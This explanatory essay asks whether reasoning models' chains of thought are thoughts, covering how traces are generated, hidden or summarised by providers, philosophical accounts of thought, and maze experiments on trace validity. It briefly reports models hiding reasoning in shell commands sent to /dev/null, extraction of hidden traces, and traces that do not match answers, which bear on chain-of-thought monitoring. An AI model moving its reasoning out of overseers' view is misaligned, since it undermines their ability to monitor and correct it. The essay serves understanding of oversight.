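# Are Reasoning Models' Traces Thoughts? What Raw, Summarised and Unreadable Chains of Thought Reveal

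## What a reasoning trace is and who gets to see it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long text before it gives its answer. The text may include a restatement of the question, attempts at a solution, checks of results, and changes of approach. Developers call this text "thinking", and researchers usually call it a "chain of thought" (CoT). "Reasoning trace" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the text is thought.

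People disagree about whether reasoning traces should be called thinking. Safety researchers read traces to learn why a model gave an answer and to catch misbehaviour. The answer to that question and the usefulness of reading traces both depend on how the text relates to the computation that produces it, which in turn depends on how language models generate text.

### How a language model writes

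A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token in the text into a list of thousands of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. At each position in the text, each layer uses an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier positions, then transforms the result with a second block of arithmetic. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model uses the top layer's list at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

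One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to the probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again for the next token. With L layers, and with h(t, k) for the activations at position t after layer k, the loop looks like this:

```
h(t, k)    =  F_k( h(1, k−1), …, h(t, k−1) )     for k = 1, …, L
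x(t+1)     ~  softmax( W · h(t, L) )
h(t+1, 0)  =  E( x(t+1) )
```

F_k is layer k. W turns the top layer's activations into one score per token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and E looks up the starting list of numbers for the token the program drew.

In the first line, k only goes up. If a result first appears at layer 40, layer 41 can use it, at this position and (through attention) at later ones, but layer 1 can't. Information from the top layers can get back to the bottom only through the sampled token, which can't hold much. In the openly downloadable gpt-oss models, the token numbers listed in OpenAI's format guide run a little past 200,000, and a choice among that many options carries less than 18 bits. That is still enough for a word or a short number, and once the token is in the text, every layer can work on it. Without writing anything, the model can perform at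 most L steps that each depend on the one before. After writing n tokens, it can have performed at most about (n + 1) × L.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, uses a sample question about finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147. Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 goes into 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Each division depends on the remainder from the one before. A model may well be able to handle numbers this small in a single pass through its layers. But two hundred-digit numbers typically need around two hundred divisions, and a network with several dozen layers cannot run that many dependent steps in one pass. If the model writes down each remainder, it can use all its layers again for the next division.

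### From a prompting trick to a training method

Researchers found in 2022 that language models solved more problems when the prompt asked them to work step by step or showed them examples of worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this technique led to models that reason without a special prompt. OpenAI's o1 (2024) first showed the approach's potential, but OpenAI released neither the model's traces nor its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1 and published its traces, its weights and an account of its training, which is why much of the public research on traces concerns R1 and related models.

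The central method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. The program rewards each attempt based on its final result, not on the text that led to it. Training then adjusts the network so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable.

DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt i gets a score A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Suppose one of four attempts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives the right attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies an attempt's score to every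 token in it, so a mistaken line in the right attempt gets the same +1.73 as the line that solved the problem.

DeepSeek first applied this to R1-Zero, a preliminary model built from a base model that had learned only to predict text. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek rewarded the model for accurate answers and for following the output format. The format came from a standing instruction under which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. DeepSeek reported that responses grew longer and performance improved as training went on, and that the model began to go back over what it had already written. In R1's traces, words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where it does this.

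R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore added rounds of supervised training for R1, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Some of the first examples were R1-Zero's own traces, filtered and corrected. A later round used about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other kinds, and a final round of reinforcement learning included safety training. R1's traces are therefore readable partly because DeepSeek trained it on selected examples, and reward for correct answers does not fully explain their form. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this holds for closed models, because their developers have not published comparable detail.

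### Where the trace stops and the answer begins

A model generates its trace and its answer in the same loop, one token at a time, and separates them with marker tokens it has learned to produce. In harmony, OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, every message has a header and content, and the header names a channel. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, the "final" channel holds what the user should see, and the "commentary" channel carries most calls to outside tools.

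OpenAI's example is the question "What is 2 + 2?". The model produces a marker for the channel, the word "analysis", a marker that opens the content, and then the trace: *User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.* After an end marker, a new message opens in the "final" channel with the content *2 + 2 = 4.*, and a last marker signals the surrounding program to stop. The guide also prints a list of 36 token numbers that appears to encode this same output. If so, 18 of the numbers are the trace, eight are the answer and ten are markers and labels, and the digit 2 is encoded as 17 in both the trace and the answer.

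Other developers use simpler markers. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 put the trace between a pair of "think" tags and the answer after the closing tag, as shown in *Reasoning Parser*, a manual page for LightLLM, a program that serves open models.

In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) stresses how ordinary this mechanism is. The only separation comes from a parser, which sends the text after the analysis channel's marker into a separate stream. Even the amount of reasoning depends on a line of text in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", whose effect the model learned in training. Because the model keeps its reasoning in that channel only by habit, reasoning can also appear elsewhere. Ronacher mentions older models that, with thinking switched off, put their reasoning into command-line instructions and sent the output to /dev/null, which discards whatever it receives.

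A trace can also stay in the model's context after the answer it precedes. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to delete old traces once the model has given a final answer, but to keep them while the model is still calling tools. By default, Anthropic keeps traces from earlier turns in its recent models' context, so a trace from the first question can still influence the fifth answer.

### Four levels of access

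Someone who wants to know how a model reached an answer might be looking at any of several objects, and people often refer to all of them as "the reasoning". Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a paper from November 2026, distinguish four, in order of their distance from the computation:

- **Internal computation:** the activations and the causal pathways through them.
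- **Raw trace:** the tokens the model generated before its final answer, exactly as it generated them.
- **Processed trace:** a summary, or a filtered or compressed version, that the provider releases in place of the raw trace.
- **User-facing explanation:** the account of the solution that appears in the interface or report.

Li and colleagues point out that each step down the list can lose information or add distortion. Their experiments cover only activations and raw traces because they worked with open-weight models (models whose trained parameters the developer has published).

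Anthropic's sample question about 1071 and 462 illustrates each level. While Claude works on it, each layer produces activations for every token of the question, the trace and the answer. These activations are numbers, and finding out whether any of them represent the remainder 147 takes separate experiments. The raw trace consists of the tokens that Claude wrote before answering. Anthropic does not publish it, so outsiders can't read it. The documentation instead prints the processed trace, a terse summary that names the Euclidean algorithm, sets out the three divisions and ends with 21. A different model writes such summaries, and the model that answers the question never receives them. In the answer, which appears under its own heading, Claude tells the user that it will divide repeatedly and take remainders.

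In the gpt-oss example, by contrast, anyone can read the raw trace. OpenAI's guide gives no summary of it, and the user-facing text contains the result without an explanation.

Even people in the field confuse the levels. Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, was asked about the model that solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, and replied that the company had released the chain of thought. It had actually released a processed trace, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described as a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

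### Who sees what

The three largest American developers do not show customers the raw trace. In late November 2026, customers using OpenAI's reasoning models, which included GPT-6.2 Astra, received a summary only if they requested one, according to the company's guide to those models. Customers see how many reasoning tokens the model used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and they pay for all of them.

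Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw trace. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default when thinking is on. Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty summary field unless the customer requests a summary, although the model has still written a trace and the customer pays for it. Several recent Claude models also write short progress notes for the user between tool calls, and the summarised view does not distinguish these notes from summaries of reasoning.

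Google's arrangement is much the same. According to the September 2026 version of its *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the answer by default and provides a "thought summary" on request. The sample response there, to a puzzle about three people and three houses, used 297 tokens for thought and 171 for the answer. Google may once have been more open, since Marjanović and colleagues noted in 2025 that the newly released Gemini 2.5 made its reasoning chains accessible.

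Customers of all three companies often hold the hidden reasoning in encrypted form. The model needs its earlier reasoning to carry on after a tool call, so the provider sends the customer a copy that only the provider can decrypt, and the customer returns it with the next request. The companies guard the contents partly because a competitor could train a model to imitate the reasoning. OpenAI removes the encrypted reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family, and Anthropic may refuse a request if the user is trying to get the model to reveal its reasoning in the answer. But a few weeks before Ronacher wrote, a paper had shown how to extract traces from closed models.

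By contrast, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the documentation for its paid service, describes a response with the chain of thought in one field and the answer in another. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read the raw trace and also record the activations, which no customer of a closed model can do.

However, users of an app built on an open model may see no more than ChatGPT's users do. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show raw traces to end users, since a trace may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary written by a second model instead. The response format it proposes can include both texts, so developers can keep the raw trace with its summary while users see only the summary.

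## What it would take for a trace to be a thought

Researchers who call traces thoughts often add that they don't mean the word literally. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's reasoning chains "thoughts", but say in a footnote that they do not assume the chains are akin to human thoughts. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the field's vocabulary, gives an early example, the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. That paper's title says that the prompts elicit reasoning, but its text leaves open whether the network is really reasoning.

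Such disclaimers rule out one meaning of "thought" without choosing another, and people use the word for at least four different things:

- a conscious episode, such as the moment when it strikes someone that the shop will be shut
- inner speech, as when someone silently tells herself to hurry
- a state with content that guides behaviour, such as the belief that the shop shuts at six, which sends her out at half past five
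- a step of written working, such as a carried digit in a sum on paper

What a trace needs to count as a thought depends on the sense of "thought". If a thought is a conscious episode, the model has to have felt experience as it writes the trace. If it is inner speech, the text has to do for the model what inner speech does for people. If it is a state with content, the text has to influence the answer through its meaning. If it is written working, the model only has to use the text as an aid and do worse without it. Two people can agree on every fact about a trace and still disagree about whether to call it a thought, or whether to use the word at all, because they have different conditions in mind.

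### Writing as part of thinking

The weakest condition is that a trace serves as written working, but some philosophers think that meeting it goes a long way towards making the trace a thought. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that written aids can be part of thinking itself.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes a player about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be as much a part of the player's thinking as ordinary mental rotation. The button does the same job, and being outside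 the skull is not by itself a reason to treat it differently. Their rule is that a process is cognitive wherever it happens if we would call it cognitive when done in the head.

Long multiplication with pen and paper is another of their examples. By their rule, the written digits are part of the thinking. The remainders in Anthropic's sample question would be too, if a model writes them down and uses them in the next division.

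However, Clark and Chalmers start from a person, who already has a mind, and ask how far that mind reaches. Nobody has settled whether a language model has a mind to extend. Their argument therefore implies only that if the computation inside the layers is thinking, the text that the model writes and reads back is part of that thinking. The condition for written working is easier to meet because the text only has to help, as it very often should on long problems.

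The best-known part of the argument concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook entry guides his actions as memory guides hers. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about beliefs from the claim about processing, and finds it more contentious.

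A trace fits the claim about processing better than the claim about belief. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that justify calling its contents beliefs: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether belief requires the last of these. A model can easily access its trace through attention, but whether it consults the relevant line has to be tested. It does not always endorse what it finds, since R1 often goes back over its own steps. Whether it consciously endorsed anything is as uncertain as whether it is conscious. A model may also need a remainder in its trace for only a single division, whereas Otto may use an entry for years.

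### Content that does the work

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inwards but wrote the wrong address in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. The two men act differently because their notebook entries mean different things. Changing the colour of the ink would not have changed where either man went. To count as a thought in the third sense, a trace has to affect the answer through its meaning.

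An experimenter could test a line in a trace with two edits. Suppose a model is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and writes that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147. The experimenter first changes 147 to 141 before the model continues. If the model works from the written remainder, it will answer 3, the greatest common divisor of 462 and 141, instead of 21. The experimenter then restores 147 and rewords the line, and the answer should stay at 21. Both results together would show that the answer depends on what the line means, and not just on its wording or its presence. If the model still answers 21 after the first edit, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the line, or it may have detected the error and redone the division, which also requires it to respond to what the line means.

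Even when its meaning matters, a sentence does not establish what state the model is in. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding an AI system requires knowing its propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires, suppositions and other attitudes towards propositions such as *it is raining*). A network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. A system that believes an earthquake has happened is also very different from one whose goal is an earthquake.

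A trace is better evidence than a list of active concepts, because it consists of whole sentences. But "the answer is 12" halfway through a trace could express a belief, a guess that the model is about to check, or a supposition that it is about to refute. The next few lines often make clear which it is, as they would with a human writer.

Chalmers places a network's active attitudes in its activations and its standing ones in its weights (the numbers fixed by training). A line of text in a trace is an output that becomes an input, not an activation or a weight. On this scheme, then, the natural candidates for a model's thoughts are its internal states, and the trace is evidence about them. But an earlier argument by Clark and Chalmers allows that the text could be more than evidence if it plays the right role in guiding what the model does.

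Chalmers also makes the condition for having content easier to meet. A thermostat probably has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes, and he uses this broader notion partly to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. If he is right, a trace could have content even if the model has no mind.

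Jerry Fodor would set a different condition. His language of thought hypothesis, as *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* summarises it, is that thoughts have a language-like structure, in which simple concepts combine by rules. This language is an inner code ("mentalese"), not English. On this view, an English sentence can express a thought but can't be one, and a fluent trace would not show that the network contains such a code.

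Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), set a much weaker condition than Fodor. He held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. A reader could test a trace by assuming the model believes what it wrote, then predicting its answer, its next tool call and its reply to a follow-up question. If the predictions keep coming true, the model meets Dennett's condition without anyone looking inside the network, whereas reading traces could never be enough to establish that it meets Fodor's.

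### Talking to oneself

The phrase "thinking in words" usually brings to mind inner speech. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, an article on inner speech in children, traces the modern interest in it to the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In Vygotsky's account, children first encounter language in exchanges with other people. They then start using the words people use to regulate one another to regulate themselves. For some years they do this aloud, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually they do it silently, as inner speech.

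A trace has a loosely similar history. A language model first learns from text that people mostly wrote for each other, and outcome-based training then rewards whatever text precedes a correct answer. But the model generates every word of its trace and reads it back, so the trace never goes silent in Vygotsky's sense and has more in common with a small child's muttering than with an adult's inner speech.

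*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the hidden traces of reasoning models as inner monologues, reminiscent of the introspection that people report, though it uses a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection. However, these monologues are "inner" because the interface hides them. DeepSeek's customers can read the same kind of text, and this doesn't change how the model works.

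It is better to compare traces with inner speech by what inner speech does for people. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* describes an experiment in which Tullett and Inzlicht kept people from talking to themselves during a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. The participants responded more impulsively, which suggests that inner speech helps with self-control. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by switching off its reasoning and seeing how its behaviour changes. If it can no longer do long arithmetic, the trace was serving as a kind of memory. If it starts following instructions it would otherwise refuse, the trace was helping with restraint.

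A trace doesn't necessarily make a model more restrained, though. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 was more likely to give harmful information than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, but it is a reason not to assume that talk does everything for a model that it does for a person.

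People also think without words, for example in mental images. *Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), concludes that inner speech performs significant functions in human cognition but varies between individuals and across the life span. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports a stronger claim by researchers who study language and thought, that language is a tool for communication and not for thinking. They found that a brain network that responds strongly when people understand or produce language does not respond when they do non-linguistic tasks that require thinking.

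That evidence is about people, and a language model may or may not have a comparable division. But if human thought doesn't require inner speech, a model that writes no trace could still have had contentful states on the way to its answer.

### Felt experience

A conscious episode is an event, while a trace is a string of tokens. If there is any experience, it accompanies the process of generating and reading those tokens, and the trace is at most a record of it, like a page of someone's notes.

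Whether a model experiences anything remains an open question, and reading its trace can't settle it. Models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe how they feel, so we would expect them to write sentences such as "I'm confused" whether or not they experience anything. Chalmers says the standard view is that current AI systems are not conscious, and adds that later ones may be.

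We can assess the other conditions without first settling that question. Clark and Chalmers point out that much of human cognition, such as retrieving a memory or processing a sentence, happens outside consciousness. Being sure that a model feels nothing therefore doesn't settle whether its trace has content that guides the model's answer.

### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. The most famous sceptical paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In most of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson changed one feature of a situation for some participants, measured whether it affected their behaviour, and asked the participants what had influenced them.

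In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising a relevant pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". In another study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all denied it.

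Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their behaviour, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

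For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports correlated only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

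They acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also do not show that people could never report such influences accurately. Critics have since objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the women did have access to their mental processes.

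Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued instead that inaccurate reports come from asking people about information they never attended to, which forces them to infer an answer. They recommended that participants think aloud, saying whatever is in their short-term memory while they work. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might have "315" in mind, then "765", and could report both. The same person adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no steps to report. Steps that become automatic with practice also drop out of the report. In their model, thinking aloud may slow people down a little but does not change how they solve the problem. Asking people to explain themselves can change it, because they have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

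Some writers, such as the blogger chrhenning in *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, apply the sceptical findings directly to reasoning models. Chrhenning argues that people's introspective reports are often stories constructed after the fact, and that models trained to produce traces do the same. But Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had acted, while a model writes its trace before its answer. The closest match to the shopper explaining her choice of stockings is a model asked to explain an answer it has already given.

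A trace is closer to thinking aloud. The main difference is that a model that stops writing often can't carry on solving the problem in the same way, so its text can be part of the reasoning as well as a report on it. On Ericsson and Simon's account, a person who stops talking can carry on, because the speech only follows the thinking. Speech may affect human thinking more than they supposed, since *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* also cites studies in which thinking aloud helped people solve problems.

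Nisbett and Wilson's argument provides a baseline for judging traces. A trace is special evidence of how the model reached its answer only if a reader who has it can explain that process better than a reader who has just the question and the answer. Ericsson and Simon give more weight to specific details that fit other evidence than to general claims, so by their standard "the remainder is 147" is worth more than "I worked through this carefully". Their account of automatic steps also suggests that a trace can have gaps without being false. Whatever the model does within a single forward pass will not appear in the text, just as a person adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report.

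In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts, and found nearly all of them in the models' traces. But when people got a problem wrong, their records became incoherent and contained more remarks about their own state of knowledge, whereas the models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. A reader used to judging human reasoning by its coherence is therefore likely to trust a wrong trace too much. The study compared only texts, so it doesn't establish whether either kind of text caused the answers.

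### Four hard cases

Some familiar human cases show how the conditions come apart. The last row of the table gives a reasoning trace for comparison.

| Case | Felt experience? | Role of inner speech? | Content guides the result? | Useful as working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division on paper | In the person, not the paper | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Diary entry about a decision, written afterwards | While writing | Perhaps, while writing | Not that decision | Not for that decision |
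| Memorised proof, recited silently without understanding | Yes | In form only | No | As an aid to recall |
| Note whose wording is irrelevant | On noticing it | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Open | In part | Varies, and researchers can test it | Often |

Many people can do long division without knowing why the method works. If someone changes a digit halfway down, the person dividing will carry on correctly from the changed number and get a different quotient, so the digits still guide the result through what they stand for. Content can therefore guide a result without much understanding or anything that resembles speech.

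To ask whether a trace is a thought, we need to specify which piece of behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write, the trace had no part in producing that answer, just as an accurate diary entry may have had no part in the decision it describes. But if the trace stays in the model's context, it can still affect the next answer. Similarly, a diary entry begins to work like Otto's notebook if the writer consults it before making a similar choice later.

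The memorised proof meets the conditions that people tend to find most impressive. The reciter is conscious, and the words run silently through his head. They may help him, if he can reach the last line only by starting from the first. But their meaning doesn't guide him. Suppose that he has learned the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and someone asks him about the square root of 4. He replaces 2 with 4 throughout and concludes that the square root of 4, which is 2, is irrational too. Someone who followed the argument would notice that one step no longer works. If a number's square is divisible by 2, so is the number, but this isn't true of 4, since 36 is divisible by 4 and its square root, 6, is not. A well-known proof may have appeared many times in a model's training data, so a flawless trace of it is weak evidence that the model can follow it, and a small change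 to the problem is a better test.

Last week's shopping list, stuck to the front door, can remind its owner to take her keys, but a blank sheet put there for the same purpose would work as well. Text could help a language model in a similar way, because even an irrelevant token gives the model another pass through its layers. If a trace helped only by providing those extra passes, it would be useful as working, but its words would have nothing to do with the answer.

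## The argument against calling traces thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University wants people to stop calling traces thoughts. The group posted its argument in April 2025 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the habit wishful, thinly supported, a source of false confidence and a possible cause of fruitless research. Their argument runs roughly like this:

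1. Calling a text a thought implies that its meaning explains the answer.
2. Correct traces and correct answers come apart, so a reader can't rely on the trace's meaning to explain the answer.
3. The label therefore misleads users, who trust answers they shouldn't, and researchers, who study the wrong things.
4. The field should drop the label.

The claim concerns only raw traces and what a human reader can learn from them. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the trace lead to the answer by steps that someone could check. They leave aside whether models reason as people do. They do not object to research into how the tokens help the model, and they exempt tool calls, which the receiving program must be able to interpret. They accept that a trace is useful as intermediate work but deny that its content reliably guides the result.

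### What the word implies

DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported an "aha moment", in which the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that people say "aha" to mark a change in their state of mind, but a model has no such state. Its next forward pass differs from the last one only because the text is one token longer.

This argument is too quick, because a single pass through dozens of layers can do a lot of computation, even though everything the model carries forward depends on the text so far. The activations that led the model to write "aha" may already have represented a mistake in the working, and later positions can use those activations through attention. Someone would have to examine the activations to find out whether this happened, because the word "aha" alone doesn't show it.

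Their more general worry goes back to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes part of a program does. In a passage that Quanta Magazine reprints, McDermott considers a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. By using that name, the researcher assumes what he ought to show, and he is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

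One reply is that scientists often give an ordinary word a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work". Marjanović and colleagues can say this of "thought", since they disclaim any likeness to human thoughts in a footnote. Some of their findings pass McDermott's test. They found that R1 had a best range of trace length for each maths problem and that its accuracy fell beyond that range, which remains true if we call the traces G0034s. But they also write that access to the traces allows a systematic study of R1's "decision-making process", and that reasoning models explore and check until they are "confident about a final answer". Those claims need evidence about the computation, and they sound natural here mainly because the traces are already called thoughts. The word can have a technical meaning, but a footnote may not be enough to exclude the ordinary one.

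### Right answers after wrong traces

R1's traces can run to many pages of ordinary English, and there is no agreed way to check whether every step follows. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on a task where a program can check each step.

The task is to find a path between two cells of a 30-by-30 grid with walls. A*, a standard search algorithm, does this by keeping a list of cells to explore. It scores each cell by adding the steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then explores the cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's neighbours to the list.

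Valmeekam and colleagues made the algorithm log each move and used the complete log as the reasoning trace. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). When the algorithm adds the cell (1, 4) to its list of cells to explore, it logs "create 1 4 c1 c2", where "c1" means one step taken from the start and "c2" means an estimated two steps to the goal. When it explores that cell, it logs a "close" line.

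They then trained models with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from mazes with their correct logs and paths. For others, the researchers shuffled the logs, so each maze came with its own correct path but the log of a search through a different maze. Another model learned from mazes and paths without logs. After training, a checking program replayed every log the models wrote. It rejected a log if any line broke the rules of A*, or if the model's final path differed from the one the log had found.

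The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type for which the model found a correct path. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while drunkard's-walk and Searchformer mazes have loops and open areas. The last column gives the share of correct paths that followed a valid log, as a range across the maze types the model could solve.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer | Valid log, among correct paths |
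|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no logs | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0–97.7% |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Searchformer, correct logs | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 81.1–93.0% |
| Searchformer, swapped logs | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 | 0% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid one. Most of their logs were invalid because a step ran into a wall or explored a cell that the search had not yet reached. Yet these models did about as well as the models trained on correct logs on Wilson mazes, and far better on Searchformer mazes. Both kinds easily beat the model that wrote no log. Repeating the Searchformer runs with different random starting weights, and with a different shuffle, gave much the same result.

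Mixing correct and swapped logs lowered accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was between 60% and 65% when a quarter, half or three quarters of the logs were swapped, and higher when all were correct or all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that models benefit from a consistent pattern in their traces, whether or not it makes sense.

The researchers also continued training with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding correct paths. The Searchformer model trained on correct logs went from solving 56.2% of Searchformer mazes to 89.1%, while its share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's validity stayed around 98% on Wilson mazes, so outcome-based training can weaken the link between trace and answer but doesn't always do so.

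### What the mazes leave open

An invalid trace can still contribute to the answer. The checker rejects a log at its first broken rule, and these logs often run to thousands of tokens. Among the models trained on correct logs, the most common fault was a line that the checker couldn't parse. A log with one garbled line may still contain the right path, which the model could then copy into its answer. Similarly, someone who drops a minus sign and restores it two lines later has written invalid working but may still have relied on it. Valmeekam and colleagues say that if validity were a reliable guide to correctness, every correct path would follow a valid log. But the two seem to go together nearly always on familiar mazes, where the figure is 97.7%.

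The harder cases are better evidence for their view. They trained one model on Wilson mazes whose correct logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved only 16.2% of them, and only about half of its correct paths came after a valid log. About 8% of all responses from the main Wilson model contained a log that obeyed the rules, followed by a path that didn't match it. In those cases the model can't simply have copied its answer from its trace.

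The swapped logs show that a model can learn to find paths without a relevant trace. They don't show that a model trained on correct logs ignores what it writes. An earlier abstract of *Beyond Semantics* presented the design as a way to test whether correct traces causally influence accuracy, but the design compares models with different training, which can reach the same accuracy in different ways. To learn whether the model trained on correct logs uses the logs it writes, an experimenter would have to change a log while the model was writing it and see whether the path changed.

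Each swapped log still records a real search through some maze, and Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that it contains general information about the domain. A model could learn from it which cells are neighbours and how costs add up along a path. Some of the benefit may therefore come from what the model learns from the logs during training, rather than from what it writes when solving a new maze.

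DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger than the maze models. It has 671 billion parameters, well over a thousand times as many, and it learned from a very wide range of text before it was trained to reason. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially those about smaller open models, might not apply to the newest commercial ones.

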